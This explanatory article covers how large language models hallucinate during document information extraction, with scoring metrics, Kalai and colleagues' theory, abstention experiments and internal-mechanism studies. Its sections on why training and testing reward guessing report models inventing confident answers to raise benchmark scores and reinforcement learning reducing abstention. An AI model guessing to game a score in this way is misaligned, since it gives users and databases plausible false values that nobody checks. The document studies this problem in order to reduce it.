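# Hallucination in large language models and its effect on information extraction

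## What hallucination means when a model extracts data from a document

Hallucination is output that a large language model presents as fact but that is false or has no support in the material the user supplied. Large language models are the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, where most people know hallucination as invented citations or song lyrics. Businesses, hospitals and research groups also use these models to turn invoices, patient records and scientific papers into database rows, where an invented value looks exactly like a real one.

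### From a document to a filled record

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its input is a single sequence that holds the user's instruction, the document and everything the model has written so far. The number of tokens the model receives at once is the context length. The model uses the sequence to calculate the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. The surrounding software picks one, often the most probable, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, until the model produces a token that marks the end. No step in this loop checks the new token against the document. The probabilities depend on the document, but also on patterns the model learned from vast amounts of other text during training.

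*ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) defines information extraction as a function that takes a document and a schema and returns structured data and evidence. The schema lists the fields to fill, each with a name, a type (text, number, date) and a description of what belongs there. The same schema is used for every document of a kind, so a company's invoice schema has to fit the invoices of all its suppliers, however different they look. The evidence for each value is its location in the document, given as a page and a box on that page. If the document has no answer for a field, the system must return null, an explicit empty value.

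Suppose a schema has ten fields for a supplier's invoice: the supplier's name, invoice number, invoice date, due date, net amount, tax, total, purchase-order number, discount and delivery date. The invoice contains only the first seven. When the model reaches the purchase-order field, it assigns some probability to null and some to a string that looks like a purchase-order number. Whether the record ends up with a null or an invented number depends on which is more likely at that point and on how the software chooses between them.

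In document classification, the model reads a document and returns a label from a fixed list of permitted values, which programmers call an enum. For invoices, the list might be "paid", "overdue" and "disputed". Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, write that hallucination occurs less often in tasks of this sort because the model selects from predefined options and has less room to fabricate. A strictly enforced list does prevent invented labels, but the model can still choose "disputed" for an invoice that nobody has disputed. Unless the list includes a value such as "insufficient evidence", the model also has no permitted way to decline.

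### Faithfulness and factuality

An output is faithful if the source document supports it, and factual if it is true of the world. For most fields in most documents, a faithful output is also factual, but the two can differ when the document contains a mistake. If an invoice lists a net amount of 1,000 euros, tax of 200 euros and a total of 1,300 euros, a faithful extraction returns 1,300 as the total. A model that returns 1,200 has added the amounts correctly, but its extraction is wrong and hides a discrepancy that an accounts clerk would want to query.

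Models do sometimes make such corrections. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) gave nine models short lists of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects and asked for sentences expressing them. They had replaced names or dates in some lists with wrong ones. Given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain, Meta's Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the true year, despite an instruction to preserve every value exactly. But the average effect was tiny. When another model, Kimi K3, rated the sentences for faithfulness from 1 to 5, those from false inputs scored about 0.05 points lower than those from true ones. Ratings from a different model showed a gap of 0.18, but they agreed less well with human ratings.

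How much a contradiction matters also depends on whether the field requires copying or inference. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, first established which answers a model gave consistently, then supplied passages that contradicted them. The contradiction made hardly any difference when the task was to copy out the sentence that answered a question. When the answer required some paraphrase or inference, every model did worse, even though it was told to rely on the passage alone. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages that contradicted its earlier answers than with passages that agreed with them. Extracting an invoice total only requires copying, but a field such as "does this contract renew automatically?" usually takes some inference, and what the model learned in training has more influence there.

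### Where the word came from

In computer vision, hallucination had long meant the useful addition of plausible detail to a blurry picture. Machine translation researchers used the word for a fault. In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues applied it to translations "completely untethered from the source material". Others had already described the problem without using the word. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) cites early work which found that neural translation systems tended to "sacrifice adequacy for the sake of fluency".

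The distinctions that extraction needs come from research on summarization. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) counts any span of a summary that the document does not support as a hallucination, even if it is true. A hallucination is intrinsic if the system wrongly combined material from the document, and extrinsic if it added material from outside. One article in the paper's data reported that Zac Goldsmith had won a party's nomination for mayor of London and named Sadiq Khan as the likely main rival. One system wrote "former London mayor Sadiq Khan", which is an intrinsic hallucination because the name and the office both occur in the article but do not belong together. Another system correctly dated the election to 2016, which is an extrinsic hallucination because the article never mentions the year.

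Maynez and colleagues then had trained annotators read one-sentence summaries that 2020 systems had generated from 500 BBC articles. More than 70% of the summaries contained hallucinations, and over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. By the same test, 77% of the summaries that BBC journalists had written also contained something the article did not support, because journalists add background they know. Maynez and colleagues therefore accepted unsupported additions if they were true and improved the summary. An extracted field, however, should record what the document contains, so a correct year that is missing from the document is still a wrong entry.

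Once chatbots began to answer questions without a source text, many authors began using "hallucination" for any false statement, and definitions still differ. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that is shown a passage listing Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street and asked where he lives. The model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher on general question answering might call it correct. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) define hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data or its input, so under their definition a model that repeats a falsehood from its training data has made a factual error but has not hallucinated.

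Authors also disagree about whether an error must be confident to count as hallucination. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought hallucination should be distinguished from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 had done so in their own work. Kim and colleagues argue that the distinction matters in practice because a confident wrong answer, unlike "I don't know", gives the reader no warning. The same reasoning applies to a database, where a plausible wrong number is less likely to be checked than a null.

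Liu and colleagues propose that every evaluation specify the "world" used to judge claims and a rule for resolving conflicts between sources. In extraction, the document is that world, and it takes precedence over any other source.

### Fabrication, omission, misattribution and abstention

Fabrication is returning a specific value where the source contains none, as when an invoice has no purchase-order number and the model returns "PO-4471". Omission is missing a value that the source does contain, as when the due date is in small print at the foot of the page and the model returns null. Misattribution is putting a real value in the wrong place, as when the model enters the due date as the delivery date, or takes the total from the next invoice in the same file. Abstention is declining to answer, with a null or an "I don't know". A null is correct for the absent purchase-order number but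 is an omission for the due date, so checking whether a null is correct requires the document.

Contextual AI, a company that builds document systems, has published an unrelated benchmark with the same name as Zhang and colleagues'. This other *ExtractBench* (2026) separates fabrication from omission because they carry different risks. Fabrication can put false information into whatever process uses the data, while omission loses true information. The benchmark counts an error as a hallucination if the answer key has null and the model returned a value. This rule is easy to automate, but it also counts the due date entered as a delivery date as a hallucination, even though the model found a real date and put it in a field that should have stayed empty. A model that invents values needs a different fix from one that confuses two kinds of date, so anyone correcting the fault needs to know which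 of the two occurred.

Misattribution is also the hardest of these errors to spot, because a search for the value will find it in the document. Zhang and colleagues describe how it arises in business documents. Dense forms repeat dates, identifiers and amounts in the same format, and merged table headers can lead a system to read every number correctly but attach it to the wrong column. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025) reports a small test of whether a language model would detect such errors. The researchers took data that people had extracted from ten publications, swapped the entries of two columns, swapped rows so that data was listed under the wrong publication, and asked the model to check the result. It flagged none of the 40 misplaced entries and cited page numbers to support them.

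### Scoring a record with ten fields

The usual way to score an extraction goes back to the Message Understanding Conferences, a series of evaluations of extraction software. For the fifth, in 1993, Chinchor and Sundheim, in *MUC-5 Evaluation Metrics*, compared each field of a system's output with an answer key that people had written. A field is correct if the two match and incorrect if they hold different values. It is missing if only the key has a value, spurious if only the system's output has one, and "noncommittal" if both are blank. Leaving aside the half credit they gave for near matches, three measures follow:

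- Precision, the share of returned values that are right, is correct / (correct + incorrect + spurious).
- Recall, the share of existing values that the system found, is correct / (correct + incorrect + missing).
- F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

In the invoice example, seven fields have values and three are blank. The model extracts six of the seven values correctly and misreads a digit in the invoice number. It also invents a purchase-order number and a discount, and returns null for the delivery date. Six of the nine values it returned are correct, so precision is 6/9, or 0.67. Recall is 6/7, or 0.86, and F1 is 0.75. If the model had returned null for all three blanks, precision would have been 6/7 and F1 0.86. Recall would have been the same, because its formula doesn't count invented values, so a developer who tracks only recall cannot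 detect them. *Optimizing Data Extraction from Materials Science Literature* (2025) describes a model with high recall and low precision as "guessing".

Another option is to score all ten cells and count a correct null as a correct answer. The inventing model then gets 7 of 10 and the restrained one 9 of 10. The table also includes two variants of the restrained model. One returns null for two values that the restrained model gets right. The other puts the due date in the delivery-date field and leaves the due date blank.

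| What the model does | Correct | Incorrect | Spurious | Missing | Correct nulls | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cells right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves all 3 blanks null | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 90% |
| Invents 2 values | 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 70% |
| Omits 2 values | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 70% |
| Misplaces 1 value | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 70% |

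Inventing two values, omitting two and misplacing one each produce two wrong cells, but they affect precision and recall differently. Invention lowers only precision, and omission mainly lowers recall. A misplaced value lowers both because it leaves one field empty and puts a wrong entry in another. F1 ranks the model that invents values above the two that omit or misplace them, though few bookkeepers would choose that order.

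Researchers have long disagreed about whether to credit a correct null. Chinchor and Sundheim left correct nulls out of their measures, while conceding that this might not seem reasonable to people who use the software. They worried that a system may leave a field blank without having determined that the value is absent, and many immature systems of the time left nearly everything blank. A program that returned ten nulls for the invoice would score 30% by cells without reading the document. Crediting correct nulls would have changed the rankings of all 17 systems on one of the previous conference's two test sets. Language models have made the opposite error more pressing. According to Zhang and colleagues, the characteristic error on dense forms is to invent a value for a blank field. Their benchmark credits correct nulls and counts every single-valued field in both precision and recall,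 so an invented value on the invoice would lower recall as well as precision.

Invention can also be measured directly, but the rate depends on the denominator. Chinchor and Sundheim's "overgeneration" divides spurious values by all the values a system returned, which for the inventing model is 2/9, or 22%. Dividing the same two inventions by the three fields that should have stayed empty gives 67%. *Optimizing Data Extraction from Materials Science Literature* applies a similar idea to whole papers by measuring how often a tool correctly returns nothing for papers that contain no relevant data. If a tool scores badly on this measure, its users will have to deal with many papers in which every extracted entry is false.

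## Why training and testing reward guessing: the analysis by Kalai and colleagues

A model that invents a purchase-order number such as "PO-4471" is guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) explains such guesses in two steps. Developers first train a model to predict text, which leads it to produce plausible falsehoods about facts it could not have learned, even if every sentence in the training data is true. They then judge the model by tests that give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing raises its score. Nature published the paper in April 2026. A preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), appeared in September 2025. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

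### Producing true statements and recognizing them

The first step concerns pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. A model that produces only true statements must in effect have rejected all the false ones, so producing true statements should be at least as hard as recognizing them. Kalai and colleagues formalize this intuition as an inequality, which shows that if a model's probabilities separate true statements from false ones poorly, the model must also generate false ones at some minimum rate.

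Kalai and colleagues divide a finite set of plausible texts into valid texts, V, and errors, E. For a question about somebody's birthday, V contains the right date and "I don't know", and E contains the 364 wrong dates. A model's error rate is the probability that a text it generates belongs to E. They assume that the training data contains only valid text. Real training data is full of mistakes, which should only make models worse, so a minimum error rate for clean data is a cautious estimate.

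Next they define a classification task called "Is it valid?". Half of its items come from the same distribution as the training data and are valid. The other half are errors picked at random from E. Any language model can act as the classifier, because it assigns a probability to every text. The rule is to label a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and to label it an error otherwise. Theorem 1 then relates the two rates:

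error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with dates. The last term, δ, measures calibration, which is how well a model's probabilities match real frequencies. For all the texts that the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, δ is the difference between their total probability under the model and their total probability in the training distribution.

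Suppose, for example, that the only texts are statements about the birthdays of 1,000 people, with one true date and 364 false ones for each person, and that the true statements are equally common. The training data covers 800 people. A calibrated model gives each statement it has seen a probability of 1/1,000 and spreads the remaining 20% evenly over all 365 dates for the other 200 people. Each of those 73,000 statements gets 1/365,000, just below the threshold of 1/364,000, so the classifier labels them as errors. It is wrong about the 200 true ones, which make up a fifth of the valid half of the test, or 10% of the whole. The theorem gives an error rate of at least 2 × 10% − 1/364 − 0, or 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is 19.9%, because one in 365 of its guesses about the other 200 people is right.

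The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. Above it, the classifier's mistakes are false texts that it labels valid. The model generates each of these with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is more than twice the text's weight of 1/(2|E|) in the test. Below the threshold, the mistakes are valid texts that the classifier labels false. Twice their total weight in the test equals the share of real text that lies below the threshold, and the share of the model's output that lies there is the same to within δ. Only a small part of that output, at most |V|/|E|, can be valid, because there are at most |V| valid texts below the threshold and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

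A model could avoid every error in the toy example by repeating only the 800 birthdays it knows. It would then put 100% of its probability on statements that account for 80% of real text, so δ would be 0.2 and the bound would drop to zero. Pretraining discourages this because it minimizes the average of −log(probability) over real texts, which becomes infinite if the model assigns any real text zero probability. More generally, Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the slope of the loss when all the probabilities above the threshold are scaled by the same factor. If δ were large, this simple rescaling would reduce the loss, so a fully pretrained model should have a small δ.

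### Facts that appear once

The misclassification rate depends on the kind of fact. Spelling follows patterns, so a good model can learn to tell "Greetings" from "Greatings" and rarely writes the wrong one. A person's birthday can't be worked out from other people's birthdays, even a thousand of them. Kalai and colleagues model such arbitrary facts as questions whose right answers are random and independent, and for which "I don't know" is also a valid response.

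How often the model will face a question it has never seen answered can be estimated with a method of Alan Turing's. In a sample, the share of observations that occur exactly once approximates the probability that the next observation will be something new. For training data, this share is the number of questions answered exactly once divided by the number of examples, N. Kalai and colleagues call it the singleton rate. Theorem 3 holds with a probability of at least 99%:

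error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should err on at least about 20% of birthday questions. More exactly, the term for the 364 wrong dates subtracts half a percentage point, and the second term subtracts another half point with a billion training examples, which leaves a minimum of 19% for a calibrated model. With only a million examples, that second term would subtract 12 points, making the guarantee much weaker.

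The number of facts that appear once in the training data gives an estimate of how many facts are missing from it, and the missing facts cause the errors. The model may have memorized every fact that appears once. The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* uses the fact that training cannot depend on answers the data lacks. Those answers can therefore be treated as if they were drawn after training, so the classifier does no better on them than a coin toss. The supplement also describes a calibrated algorithm that comes close to the minimum error rate. It memorizes every answer it sees. For other questions, it declines as often as the training text does and otherwise picks an answer at random. This is why adding "I don't know" to the training data doesn't solve the problem. A calibrated model learns how often people decline a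 question, which has no connection to whether the model has seen the answer.

Capitals are as arbitrary as birthdays, but all of them appear many times in the training data. Their singleton rate is therefore zero, so the theorem gives no minimum error rate, and models rarely get them wrong. References to books and articles also tend to appear repeatedly, yet models are known for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that these errors come from a poor model, which stores or represents the information badly. Their clearest example of a poor model involves counting letters. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. It receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and answered correctly.

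The result on rare facts goes back to Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, who did not consider prompts or "I don't know" answers. Their example was a post about who ate what for lunch, where and why. If half of such posts appear only once in the training data, about half of the similar statements a calibrated model generates should be false. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, found that a model cannot avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration, as long as it still generates statements absent from its training data. Their proof assumes that true statements are rare among all possible ones and that the model cannot tell which unseen statements are true. Kalai and colleagues cite experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely confirm the relationship between hallucination, singletons and calibration.

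### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Hallucination is still avoidable in a finished product because, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains, models can abstain. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates. It uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. By Theorem 1, such a system must be badly calibrated, but calibration is a by-product of pretraining and later training can change it. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model for good outputs.

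Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) had proved an apparently opposite result in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. In their formal setting, every input has exactly one correct output, and a model hallucinates if it gives a different output for at least one input. Their proof uses Georg Cantor's diagonalization technique. They list all models in rows and all inputs in columns, then define the correct output for the first input as something other than what the first model produces, the correct output for the second input as something other than what the second model produces, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong at least once, and a variant of the construction makes each one wrong on infinitely many inputs.

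The two conclusions differ because they rest on different definitions of an error. Kalai and colleagues always treat "I don't know" as valid, while in the formal world of Xu and colleagues it is an error unless it happens to be the one correct output. Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and their practical conclusion covers only models that must eventually answer some question outside their training data. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, describes a related theorem by Bastounis and colleagues, which states that a system that always answers, and reasons consistently across rephrased versions of a question, must hallucinate infinitely often on some classes of problems, including one in basic arithmetic. The solution there is also a function that says "I don't know".

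Also, a model that is wrong on infinitely many inputs may still rarely give users a wrong answer. For example, there are infinitely many possible questions longer than a million characters, but hardly anyone asks one. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove that with enough good training data and suitable algorithms, the probability of hallucination can be made arbitrarily close to zero, even if every model is wrong on infinitely many inputs. They conclude that developers should attribute frequent hallucinations to the data or the algorithm.

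Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, agrees that "I don't know" should not count as an error but doubts that this is enough. A system told that 1+1=2 and that x×2=x+x should be able to work out 1×2 without being told the answer. A system that draws such conclusions in a changing world will sometimes draw wrong ones, and one that draws none is just a database. A model can therefore avoid every falsehood by always declining to answer, but it can't be useful on new questions without some risk of error. How much risk it takes depends partly on how its developers score it.

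### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Under accuracy scoring, a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A model with no information about someone's birthday still has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point if it answers "10 September". Some answer always has a chance of being right, so declining never gives the best expected score.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks that popular leaderboards use and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, scores chat responses from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a response that does not help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair one with problems such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so a model that declines to answer may still score lower than one that invents something. Ravikumar checked four widely used benchmarks, including the multiple-choice exam MMLU, and found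 that none rewards declining.

Accuracy alone can hide a large difference in error rates. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it made more than three times as many errors. With a prompt to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate than o4-mini, at 21.8% against 20.2%.

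It is less certain how far this incentive explains what models do. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data, architectures and training methods with benchmark scores in mind, which is plausible, but they did not train models under different scoring rules and compare them. OpenAI itself writes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Two studies that Ravikumar summarizes provide more direct evidence. Yin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that involve no software tools, and the models became more likely to call tools that were not available. The training rewarded only correct numbers, so declining to answer earned no reward. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two pairs of models and found that training for reasoning made them 24% worse at abstaining on average.

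### Setting the price of an error

A test can discourage guessing by subtracting points for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is p − L × (1 − p). Answering beats declining on average when this is above zero, which happens when p is greater than L/(1 + L). Kalai and colleagues call L/(1 + L) the threshold, t.

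For L = 3, the threshold is 3/4. An answer that is 70% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2, so the model should decline. At 80%, the expected score is 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2, so the model should answer.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
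| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The preprint mistakenly gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2. Awarding t points for declining to answer, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one creates the same incentive. Kalai and colleagues used this version in their experiment because it is simpler to explain.

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea that exams such as the SAT once used. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself, which they call an open rubric, and doing so in the main benchmarks rather than in separate hallucination tests. No single penalty suits every use, since an invented acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for an elevator. If the penalty is unstated, a model that tends to abstain scores better when it is high, and a model that tends to guess scores better when it is low. Stating the penalty in the prompt lets the same model guess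 when it is low and abstain when it is high.

### The two-answer experiment

Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to reduce hallucination. In February 2026, they put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading models: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They compared each model's ordinary answers with those produced by a consistency check, in which the model answers the question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers agree. The output is the first answer if they agree and "I don't know" otherwise.

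Each cell in the table gives the average score without the check and then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Penalty of 1, not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
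| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With a penalty of 1, the score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so the first two columns also give the error rates. The check cut Gemini 3 Pro's error rate from about 28% to 9% and raised the share of questions the model declined from 1% to 30%. The check also lowered accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61, so anyone who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the prompt stated a penalty of 1, the check raised the score from 0.46 to 0.55.

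The check also improved scores when the scorers applied the penalty without announcing it, so most of the incentive comes from the penalty itself. Announcing the penalty made some models more careful even without the check, and Grok 4 went from 0.02 to 0.22. In the condition for accuracy with a stated rule, errors carry no penalty and declining is pointless, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with a prompt that picks the better of the two answers. The gains in that column therefore don't show that a method based on abstention can be harmless to accuracy.

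Higher penalties showed that the models were overconfident. At L = 3 and L = 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so a program that always declined to answer would have scored higher. With one exception, they abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough.

Smaller models may not respond to the threshold at all. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. At a threshold of 0.75, adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Moon also told the models how likely a proposed answer was to be right and asked whether to give it. On a scale where 1 means following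 the stated rule and 0 means ignoring it, the models averaged 0.04.

Confidence does seem to affect when larger models decline to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, given no threshold, was as likely to abstain as to answer when its estimated confidence was about 77%. But a developer who sees a model decline more often after a change to the prompt can't assume that it is now taking the consequences of an error into account, because the new prompt may only have made it clear that declining is allowed.

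### What carries over to extraction

The result on rare facts is about recall from memory. A purchase-order number may appear nowhere except on one invoice, but the model doesn't have to remember it when that invoice is in the prompt. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must hallucinate about a document it has been given, since one can compare the output with the document and discard whatever lacks support. Theorem 1 has a version that covers prompts, including those that contain an invoice, but its minimum error rate is only as high as the model's difficulty in telling valid values from errors, which can be close to zero when the invoice is in the prompt.

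The error rate isn't always close to zero when the answer is in the prompt. A model may miscount the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", for example, and misreading a digit or putting a date in the wrong field is the same kind of error. These errors come from a poor model and don't depend on how often a fact appears in the training data. If a schema asks for a supplier's tax number that isn't on the invoice, a model may also supply one from its training data, and for a small supplier it will probably be wrong.

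The incentive to guess carries over more directly, although null complicates the comparison. "I don't know" is never the right answer to a SimpleQA question, whereas a null can be correct or an omission. Suppose the model assigns a 60% probability to an invoice having no purchase-order number and a 10% probability to its best candidate being right. If the developer measures only recall, the candidate has a 10% chance of earning credit and null has none, so the model should guess. If correct nulls count, null is the better choice. Now suppose the invoice clearly has a due date, but because of a smudge the model is only 30% confident in its reading. Null is certain to be wrong, so the model should guess even if correct nulls count. Only a penalty for wrong values would change that. If a form requires an entry in every field, the model can't return null at all.

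F1 penalizes wrong values somewhat, because they lower precision. It equals twice the number of correct values, divided by the sum of the number of values returned and the number that exist. Adding a value to a record therefore raises the score if the chance that it is right exceeds half the current F1. The restrained model from the invoice example had an F1 of 0.86, so an extra guess raises its score if it is more than 43% likely to be right. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, this threshold cannot exceed 50%, and a team that optimizes for F1 accepts some entries that are more likely wrong than right. That may be acceptable for a search index but not for a payment system.

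Some of the limits that Kalai and colleagues concede matter more for extraction than for trivia. They treat a response with one falsehood the same as a response with ten, so a record with one wrong field out of ten would count as an error. They sort responses into right, wrong and declined, whatever the size of the error, although a total that is off by a factor of ten has very different consequences from one that is off by a cent. They also note that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question in real life. A company that processes invoices could state one, and could set it higher for bank details than for delivery dates.

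Moon's results suggest applying that threshold outside the model. The model gives its best answer and estimates the probability that it is correct, and ordinary software keeps the answer only if that estimate meets the threshold. Raising the threshold therefore can't increase the number of answers kept. The estimates first have to be adjusted using questions with known answers, and the choice of questions matters. When Moon made the adjustment on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the method did worse at a threshold of 0.75 than telling the model that it could abstain.

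## What happens inside a model when it departs from its source

The statistics of training explain why models tend to guess, but not why a model returns a wrong value when the right one is in its prompt. To find out, researchers examine the model's internal calculations. Some record internal signals and check which ones accompany wrong answers, but this establishes only a correlation. Others change a signal while the model runs and see whether its answer changes, which is much better evidence of a cause. Both methods require access to the model's internals, so most of this work uses small open models.

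### Copying and remembering

The network holds a long list of numbers for each token in the prompt, and a series of layers updates these lists in turn. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers process the information at each position separately. Feed-forward layers also hold much of what the model learned in training. Each attention layer contains many parallel units called heads. Each head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens so far and brings in information from each token in proportion to its weight. After the last layer, the network converts the numbers at the current position into a score for every token that could come next.

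To copy an invoice number, a model has to move it from its position in the invoice to the position where the model is writing. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) traces this copying to a special set of attention heads, whose activity correlates with whether a model stays faithful to its input. *DeCoRe* (2024) reports that switching off ten such heads made Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model hallucinate on a question whose document contradicted common knowledge.

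### Tables and graphs written out as text

Many business documents contain tables, which usually reach a language model as one long sequence of text. In *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of error inside the model when such a sequence contains the answer. They wrote their data as triples, such as "Conspiracy release_year 2001" for a film's release year. A table cell becomes a triple of row, column header and value. In the main experiment, Llama 2 7B, an older Meta model, answered 5,000 questions about films. Each prompt contained about 20 triples, including those needed for the answer.

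The first signal, Structural Shortcut Reliance (SSR), measures where attention goes while the model writes its answer. Li and colleagues identify the core triples, which form the shortest path from the subject of the question to the correct answer. Then they calculate:

SSR = attention on the core triples − attention on the rest of the input

Li and colleagues average this measure over all layers, heads and answer tokens. The median was 0.727, meaning about 86% of the attention went to the core triples. They regard a high value as a sign of a shortcut, in which the model gives little attention to the surrounding facts that could confirm or rule out an answer.

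The second signal, the Semantic Alignment Score (SAS), measures how closely the model's internal state matches the evidence. For each answer token, Li and colleagues take a vector (a list of numbers) from a layer near the end of the network and use cosine similarity to compare it with a similar vector for each core triple and its neighbors. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. SAS is the average of each token's highest similarity across the answer.

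Wrong answers had a higher SSR and a lower SAS on average, but both signals correlated only weakly with correctness (−0.05 for SSR and 0.15 for SAS). SSR alone accounts for about 0.2% of the variation in correctness, and SAS for about 2%. The two signals together were more informative. Li and colleagues split the answers at the median of each signal and compared the share of wrong answers in the resulting groups. They repeated this with film questions that require two linked facts and with 2,000 questions about Wikipedia tables.

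| Signals | Films, one fact | Films, two facts | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low SSR, high SAS | 5.0% | 14.8% | 80.9% |
| High SSR, high SAS | 9.5% | 36.4% | 84.1% |
| Low SSR, low SAS | 22.2% | 18.4% | 87.5% |
| High SSR, low SAS | 10.9% | 54.4% | 85.9% |

Answers with low SSR and high SAS had the lowest error rate in all three tests, and the highest rate always occurred with low SAS. Attention, measured by SSR, was less consistently related to errors. Among answers with low SAS, those with high SSR had half the error rate of those with low SSR on one-fact questions, but three times the rate on two-fact questions. On tables, which are closest to business documents, more than 80% of answers were wrong regardless of SSR and SAS. Li and colleagues count any answer that differs too much from the answer key as a hallucination, so a number from the wrong row counts the same as an invented one.

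Li and colleagues conclude that the feed-forward layers fail to incorporate the evidence and the model falls back on what it learned in training. That is possible, but SAS is calculated from values that combine the output of all the earlier layers, including attention, so a low score doesn't show which kind of layer failed. They call the analysis observational. They found the same pattern in newer models with 8 and 14 billion parameters but did not test larger ones.

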